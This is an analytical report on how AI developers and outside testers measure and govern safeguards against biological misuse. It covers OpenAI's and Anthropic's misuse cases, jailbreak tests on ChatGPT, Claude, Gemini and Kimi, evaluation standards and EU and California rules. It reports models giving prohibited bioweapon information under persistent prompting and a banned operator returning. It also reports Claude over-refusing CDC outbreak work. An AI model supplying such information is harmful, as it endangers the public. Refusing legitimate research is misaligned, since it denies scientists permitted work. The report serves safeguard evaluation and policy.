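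OpenAI banned the accounts but didn't tell the authorities, and US law didn't require it to. It told the Journal that it designs its models to refuse harmful requests, tests them before release, and can identify and disrupt attempts to obtain harmful biological information. It also said it refers such queries to law enforcement when it considers the danger credible.

The bans show that OpenAI noticed at least these users, although Pearl points out that the Journal doesn't fully explain how. But banning users after they receive an answer does little to stop someone who needed only one.

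It is harder to tell why the model answered. The Decoder reports that OpenAI employees kept finding problematic answers after GPT-5's release, and that the company still lowered the model's risk rating that autumn. OpenAI would need better tests if the ones before release missed these answers, or a stricter standard if those tests found similar answers and the company accepted them.

Executives had reportedly also told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, because refusals would hinder health researchers. That concern had some basis, as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had trouble using Claude to trace a virus outbreak on a cruise ship earlier in 2026 because the model refused questions containing the word "pathogen" (Digi.no's *KI-chatboter blir lurt til å gi oppskrifter på biologiske våpen* (2026)).

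OpenAI has since published one enforcement figure, announcing on 30 October that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. It also announced new limits on what ChatGPT will say about weapons and past mass attacks. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that the company gave no breakdown, so the figure could include many biological cases or none. The Community Safety Report that OpenAI plans to publish in 2027 (Constantin, *ChatGPT teen safety*, 2026) may give more detail.

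### Five research projects on Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which working scientists used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. The company believes it was the first private company to publicly share evidence of this kind about its own platform.

Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm. According to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, the company withheld their names, institutions and countries partly because it was uncertain about their aims. Anthropic itself says it withheld these details because identifying the scientists could put them in danger.

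| Case | What the biological filter did | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A platform serving dozens of life-science researchers | Blocked the request that led to the investigation | Banned linked accounts, worked with partners against the network behind them, informed other AI companies and governments |
| 2. One researcher, thousands of messages over several weeks | Kept the work on Anthropic's weakest class of models | Banned the user |
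| 3. A reseller with more than a dozen customers | Did not block one customer's grant application | Banned the account |
| 4 and 5. Two researchers on state-supported programmes | Mostly did not intervene, by design | Banned their accounts for breaking its rules on where it offers Claude |

The first case shows that a filter can prompt an investigation as well as block a request. In May 2026, a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. A block alone is poor evidence against a user, but the application also indicated that a military research institute would carry out the work, so Anthropic opened a wider investigation. This uncovered a platform that gave researchers access to Claude from places where Anthropic doesn't offer it.

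The platform was much harder to close than to find. Its operator regained access within days, and its customers continued to reach Claude. Some requests that Claude would have refused went to another company's model instead. The research also continued, and Claude later helped edit some of its written results. This is a rare public example of how long an account ban lasted against an organised operator.

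Anthropic regards the second case as a success for its filters, because they left the researcher with models that could offer only limited help. It describes that help as "primarily clerical assistance" with data analysis and study design, and estimates that a more capable model would have contributed substantially more. That seems a fair reading, but the help was limited because those models were weak, which is also why Anthropic guards them less strictly. If the least protected models keep improving, as they have every year so far, people will get more help from them under the same safeguards.

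In the third case, a customer used Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application in about an hour, including the hypothesis, experimental design and statistical plan. In the last two cases, Anthropic had built its filter to stop novices from making known weapons, but the scientists were working on new compounds that could become either medicines or toxic agents. The filter therefore did what Anthropic intended, and a refusal benchmark based on the same intention would have scored it as a success.

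Anthropic banned the scientists in the last two cases because of their location. Someone doing the same work in a country Anthropic serves would not have broken that rule, and it's unclear whether the company would have noticed. Across the five cases, the most useful clues were often about the user and the institution, and this information may not be available to a filter that checks a single request. Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer advanced biological abilities is through trusted access, supported by records of how people use the models. The cases support this conclusion, although Anthropic had already adopted this policy for its Mythos models.

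None of the five cases involved Fable or Mythos, but this is very little evidence of how well Fable's much broader filters work. Anthropic released Fable 5, its current public model, in June, and it had already discovered four of the cases or banned the users by the end of May.

### What outside testers found in the same products

Outside testers also attacked products that people were using. Cisco's researchers found that single-question tests poorly predicted how well leading models resist a persistent user (Geller, *Leading AI models are more vulnerable to malicious prompts than vendors claim*). They also obtained information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini (Constantin, 2026, *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*). In July, the security company Mindgard found that it could get two of Moonshot's Kimi models to give prohibited information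 about biological weapons (Vallance, 2026, *Chinese AI tool told researchers how to make bioweapons*, BBC).

Moonshot began an internal review and told the BBC that it welcomed outside input and was discussing the findings with Mindgard. According to the extremism research network GNET, other developers have responded to similar tests by objecting that many of them used earlier models and that newer ones would refuse some of the most serious requests. They also say the examples don't "meaningfully increase" an untrained person's ability to cause harm.

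The first reply is a reasonable description of current products, but it doesn't cover the answers people received while the earlier models were current. Older models can also stay in use for a long time, as Anthropic's second case shows. The second reply concerns uplift, which neither the testers nor the developers can establish from a transcript alone.

### Known cases and unknown totals

One case of a deployed model giving a member of the public accurate and dangerous instructions is enough to show that its safeguards have failed, however high its refusal rate on a benchmark. The developer can then trace which layers missed the request and test whether a repair works. Real cases also reveal behaviour that a benchmark of separate questions can't, such as people moving to a weaker model, switching to a competitor or coming back after a ban.

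To work out how often safeguards fail, a company would need to know how many people made dangerous requests and how many of them got useful answers. The number of cases it reports doesn't give that rate, because it depends on how much misuse there is, how much of it the company detects, and how much it chooses to publish. A company might well report more cases in a year when misuse had fallen if it had doubled the size of its investigations team, and it would have little to report if it kept no records.

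Anthropic came closest to giving a total against which to judge the five cases, which it had selected as especially notable. It examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential. But the search covered only activity that Anthropic could connect to those institutions, so it would miss lone amateurs and state researchers who hid their connection well. Anthropic also didn't publish how many of the 35 efforts worried it.

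Companies could estimate some of what they miss by comparing two ways of detecting it. Suppose a filter flags 60 accounts that turn out to be dangerous, a separate team of investigators finds 50, and 30 accounts appear on both lists. The investigators found half of the accounts that the filter had flagged. If the two methods work independently, they probably found about half of all the dangerous accounts, which would put the total at

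(60 × 50) / 30 = 100

Together the two methods found 80 different accounts, so about 20 would remain undiscovered. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations. It underestimates the total when both methods miss the same careful users, which is likely here, and it fails completely if investigators look only at accounts the filter has already flagged. Still, a rough minimum would be more informative than a list of cases.

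It is also hard to tell what users intend. People who ask chatbots about biological weapons include curious students, novelists, journalists and researchers testing the safeguards. CybersecAsia reports that it is unclear whether attempts on other companies' chatbots were malicious or stress tests. The experts who reviewed the ChatGPT exchanges could judge whether an answer was accurate, but that doesn't show what the person planned to do with it. In one of its cases, Anthropic had weeks of messages and still declined to say that the researcher meant harm.

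### Accurate answers and real uplift

Even an accurate answer may give little uplift. Pearl thinks reliable books are probably still more dangerous than chatbots. The Decoder leaves open whether chatbots create a new risk or only make existing information easier to find. An attacker would also need laboratory skill. In Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*, Gustavo Palacios, a virologist at Mount Sinai who previously worked in a US Defense Department laboratory, compares viruses to complex machines. The article stresses that making a viable virus takes specialist knowledge, equipment and repeated practice. This is consistent with the trial by Hong and colleagues, in which few novices finished the core laboratory tasks with or without AI.

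This argument is much less reassuring about the scientists in Anthropic's cases. They were already trained, and some appeared to have the laboratories and materials that a novice lacks. A model could still save them time or suggest a better experiment without teaching them any laboratory skills.

Measuring that benefit would require knowing how the projects would have gone without Claude. Anthropic estimated the uplift in its second case by reading the exchanges, which provides some evidence but no comparison group. In the third case, an hour is much less time than a scientist would normally need to write a grant application, but the experiment itself would still have to be done, and it is unclear from the published account whether the work received funding. In the first case, the research continued after the filter blocked the original request. Claude's help may not have mattered much, or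 the researchers may have found what they needed in another model.

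## A proposed common standard, and what developers must report

GPT-5.6 Sol scored very differently in OpenAI's and SecureBio's tests. Both scores may be accurate, but a regulator has no agreed rule for deciding which one matters or how high it should be. In June 2026, Bhuvana Sudarshan and Luca Righetti proposed the beginnings of such a rule in *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*. GovAI, a non-profit that researches AI policy, published the proposal after extensive feedback but without formal peer review.

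### The seven recommendations

Sudarshan and Righetti organise their seven recommendations around four principles: comparability across companies, attention to how a model is deployed, safeguards that change over time, and protection of legitimate science.

Under the proposed standard, developers would report results on shared benchmarks so that models can be compared. They would break these results down by category of biological risk and include the false-positive rate on harmless prompts. They would also report, in a standard form, how easily someone can bypass the safeguards and how well the model performs once they are bypassed.

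Current reporting falls short of the proposed standard. Several developers have published BioTIER refusal rates, but some left out the score for harmless prompts or the breakdown by risk. Companies' own tests are even harder to compare. In an August update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI warned readers generally not to compare its new scores with those in older system cards, because its policies, graders and datasets change.

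Robustness results use units that can't be converted into one another. Anthropic reported people and hours in 2025, OpenAI reported GPU-hours, and FAR.AI estimated costs in dollars. FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) proposes a simpler pass-or-fail test. A developer meets its minimal standard by deploying reasonable, up-to-date safeguards against a designated set of widely available jailbreaks. Several leading models do not meet it. Passing would be useful evidence of protection against those jailbreaks, but not against new ones that an attacker finds.

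Sudarshan and Righetti also want a separate judgment for each major deployment configuration. A single rating would have hidden the weakness that SecureBio found in GPT-6.2 Astra only when the biological filters were off. Limiting these judgments to major configurations keeps the work manageable but could leave gaps. For example, few people would have counted the contractor chats that Anthropic's classifiers missed as a major configuration.

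Under two further recommendations, developers would specify how their safeguard requirements strengthen as biological uplift increases within a capability tier, and report how they reassess their safeguards after new findings. OpenAI's High tier covers both its models of mid-2025 and the much more capable GPT-6 Astra, so outsiders can't infer much from the tier alone about how strong the safeguards should be. But uplift within a tier is hard to measure, so developers would probably have to rely on benchmark scores instead. AISI's principles already include a plan for reassessment, and the changes SecureBio found in released models suggest that a yearly check is too infrequent.

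The last two recommendations are for trusted-access programmes as models become more scientifically capable, and for compensating oversight wherever a developer relaxes a model's restrictions. OpenAI and Anthropic already run such programmes, but have published little evidence about how well the oversight works. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) addressed who should get access to specialised biological software in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), which bases the decision on both the tool's risk and the type of access a user would receive. NTI argues that letting people use a tool through a supervised interface, instead of downloading it, can make access broader as well as safer.

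### Safeguard levels and the layers nobody tests

Sudarshan and Righetti don't consider the seven recommendations a complete way to judge whether safeguards are adequate. They argue that today's evaluations focus largely on the model and leave out some of the protections around it, including access controls and monitoring after release. They outline a preliminary framework of questions that evaluators would need to answer about every layer of protection. They also sketch how the answers could be combined into composite "safeguard levels", which would help evaluators decide whether a deployment is adequately protected against a particular kind of threat actor, since safeguards that stop a novice might not stop a trained team.

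A level would be easier to write into a policy than a dozen separate scores, but its meaning would depend on how evaluators combined those scores. Suppose they scored four layers out of ten. A product with scores of 9, 9, 9 and 1 would have the same average as one with 7 on every layer, even if an attacker could get everything they needed through the weak layer. Using the lowest score would distinguish the two products, but it would understate the first one's protection if the other layers reliably caught what the weak one missed. The right rule depends on how the layers fail together, and there is little evidence on this. The Frontier Model Forum calls measuring the resilience of safeguards "an active research area".

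The lack of tests for access controls is a serious problem. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of safeguards for biological AI, ranks access control as the most consequential layer because it determines whether developers can enforce the later ones. OpenAI published no test results for this layer with GPT-6 Astra.

Identity checks and account bans can be tested. Clymer and colleagues included a red team that works only on identity checks. Evaluators could also open authorised test accounts, behave like suspicious customers, and measure how long the company takes to act and how easily a banned tester returns. A standard could require every developer to report such results. Anthropic has reported a case in which the operator of a banned platform quickly returned.

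### STREAM: a standard for capability tests

Righetti had already helped write a related standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a checklist for reporting chemical and biological benchmark results that drew on consultation with 23 experts. It covers the threat a test represents, how the testers built and graded it, how they got the best performance from the model, the scores and their uncertainty, the comparison with human performance, and the conclusions. Medical researchers have long used similar checklists for clinical trials. STREAM measures only the quality of the report, so a developer could score well by thoroughly describing a poor test.

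Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the checklist to the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In most cases two analysts graded each test separately, all three authors settled the disagreements, and the companies had a chance to object. The checklist has 28 criteria, but some are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, so at most 23 apply to any one test.

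At least one report partly met 16 of the 23 criteria, and at least one fully met eight. Individual tests met considerably fewer. The best-documented test in the Opus 4 report met or partly met 11 of 23, and the best-documented Gemini test met 5 of 19. None of the reports gave an example question, a full account of how the testers got the best performance from the model, or the results that would have changed the company's conclusion.

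Missing details can change what a result appears to mean. OpenAI used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test in which the model picks a single correct answer, and reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%, which looks like no progress. On SecureBio's harder version, in which the model must identify all the correct answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

Reed and colleagues chose reports that were already among the most detailed, so the industry as a whole was probably less open at the time. They also had the impression that reporting was improving. The results are well over a year old, and the grading involved the judgment of people who had helped write the standard.

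STREAM mostly doesn't cover safeguards because it is about what a model can do. It excludes red-teaming, and its only criterion directly about safeguards requires developers to state which ones were active during a test. A developer could test a helpful-only model and meet every criterion without telling readers how well the public product is protected.

Much of the checklist would still be useful for safeguard tests. For example, STREAM includes the number of test items and a measure of uncertainty, and OpenAI reported neither with its refusal rates for GPT-6 Astra. A safeguard version would also need entries for the attackers' skill, the time they spent, the feedback they received and the number of legitimate requests blocked. Developers should also state beforehand which result would delay the release.

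### What the EU Code requires

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has placed obligations on developers of general-purpose AI models, with extra duties for the most advanced models. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the Code as a voluntary way to show compliance. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Meta. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Developers that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show by other means that they do.

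The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) includes chemical and biological weapons among the risks that every signatory has to assess. Signatories commit to safeguards that suit how they release the model and are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks. Trained refusals alone would seem to fall short of this standard for a highly capable open-weight model, because users can remove them.

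By the time of release, a signatory normally gives the EU's AI Office a report that includes:

- why it considers the risk acceptable, and what would invalidate that reasoning;
- the versions of the model on offer and how their safeguards differ;
- all evaluation results needed to understand the risk, with at least five random examples from each relevant test;
- a comparison of the risk with safeguards in place and with the model's abilities fully drawn out;
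- the limitations of the safeguards.

None of the public reports that Reed and colleagues checked included example questions or conditions for changing the conclusion, so the AI Office should receive more than the public did in 2025. The Code's requirements for public disclosure are much weaker. Signatories publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce the risk, and they can remove details that would weaken their safeguards.

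The Code also covers changes after release. A signatory must update its report when something materially undermines its case for release, and usually at least every six months for its most capable models. If a deliberate change to the model prompts the update, the developer must complete a new assessment before releasing the change. If OpenAI deliberately loosened a filter before GPT-5.5's score on BioTIER fell, the Code would have required a prior assessment only if the change materially undermined the company's case for release. A series of small changes might never meet that condition.

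The Code (Samwald and colleagues) also requires signatories to give enough independent evaluators free access to the public model and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similarly safe to one already assessed. Companies normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. SecureBio used this kind of access to find the weakness in GPT-6.2 Astra, though the Code's provision covers testing after a model reaches the market.

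The Code sets no required refusal rate, names no benchmark for biological safeguards and leaves developers to define their own risk tiers. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. It can request information, demand access to a model or order a recall. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

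### What California requires

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The law took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a developer must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework describes how the company applies safeguards, reviews whether they are adequate before release, and uses third parties to assess their effectiveness. With each new or substantially modified model, the company must also publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the extent of outside involvement. The law doesn't specify how much safeguard testing a company must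 do or require it to publish a refusal rate.

SB 53 also defines danger more narrowly than most refusal benchmarks do. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The definition excludes information publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model, so a model that repeated a dangerous passage from a library book could fail a BioTIER prompt without creating a catastrophic risk under the law.

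The duty to report incidents is similarly limited. For biological misuse, it applies only when a catastrophic risk has caused actual harm. An accurate answer that nobody acted on wouldn't qualify, so the law probably would not have led to the disclosure of the ChatGPT exchanges. The EU Code at least treats a near miss as a possible reason to update the developer's report.

California's SB 53 gives some legal weight to what companies choose to publish by forbidding materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how they manage it, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. Companies can redact what they publish to protect public safety or trade secrets, but must explain the redaction where possible and keep the original for five years.

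| GovAI recommendation | EU Code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared benchmarks, with results by risk category and false positives | No common benchmark; relevant results go to the AI Office | No common benchmark; public summaries of risk assessments |
| Standard reporting of robustness | Safeguards must be "sufficiently robust"; no set measure | No set measure |
| Judgment for each major configuration | Description of each version and its safeguards | Report for each new or substantially modified model |
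| Stronger safeguards as uplift rises within a tier | Developer sets tiers and safeguards | Developer sets thresholds |
| Reassessment after new findings | Update when the reasoning weakens, and usually every six months for top models | Yearly review of the framework |
| Trusted access with extra oversight | Vetted access is one suggested safeguard | No specific provision |

Both systems depend heavily on documents that the companies write themselves. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that new legislation increasingly uses these frameworks to hold companies accountable, and ask what the frameworks commit each company to do. A company with a vague framework has fewer specific commitments that it can be held to. SecureBio sees no durable system in the United States as a whole for evaluating leading models before release, and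 reports that officials raised concerns about Fable's safeguards through informal channels.

### The dispute over a common standard

One objection is that companies can train for a shared benchmark. Even without such training, a fixed test becomes less useful over time. For example, OpenAI had to write harder tests of prohibited content after its older ones became "relatively saturated".

Supporters of standardisation have several partial answers to the concern that developers will game a common test. SecureBio keeps some BioTIER prompts hidden, and the EU Code bars signatories from training on independent evaluators' test runs without permission. Reporting false positives makes it harder to score well by refusing everything, and reporting robustness helps expose a model that has learned only the standard questions. These measures won't eliminate the problem, but a company can train for its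 own private test even more easily, and outsiders are less likely to notice.

The objection about disclosure is harder to answer, because the detailed breakdown by risk category that GovAI recommends might reveal the kind of weak spot that Marshall and colleagues chose not to name. A sensible compromise is to publish results for broad categories, such as the most dangerous prompts and the dual-use ones, and give finer results only to developers and government evaluators. For sensitive details of capability tests, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that an independent third party receive the full information and publicly vouch for it. Readers would have to trust the third party, but that is still better than having only the company's word.

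A common standard could also cause every developer to overlook the same danger. Marshall and colleagues respond that differences between companies create their own danger, "safeguard arbitrage," in which a user gets from one model what another refuses. Suppose three models each refuse 90% of a set of dangerous requests. If their misses are independent, a user who tries all three will get answers to about 27% of the requests (1 − 0.9³). If all three miss the same requests, the figure falls to 10%, but every model answers those requests.

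Shared rules therefore help most when they set a minimum and leave companies free to add protections. The EU Code leaves some room for this by encouraging alternative methods that achieve equal or better safety. A reporting standard carries less of this risk than a standard list of what to refuse, since two companies can report in the same format while protecting against different things. A minimum does little, however, if a capable model from a company outside the agreement will answer requests that the others refuse.

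Some of the hesitation is about timing. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) calls evaluating and governing the most advanced AI a young discipline, and a rule based on today's tests could be out of date within a year. Sudarshan and Righetti think developers can act on their seven recommendations now while the rest of the framework develops. That seems right for reporting, where a mistake would mainly waste some paperwork. It is less clear for binding safeguard levels, because a badly chosen level could block useful research or let a weak product pass.

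Harvard's Belfer Center warns that excessive regulation could slow biomedical research and that weak regulation could permit catastrophic misuse. It proposes that the US government authorise a market of licensed private auditors to enforce biological safeguards. These auditors would need a measurable definition of adequate protection, which neither the EU Code nor SB 53 provides.
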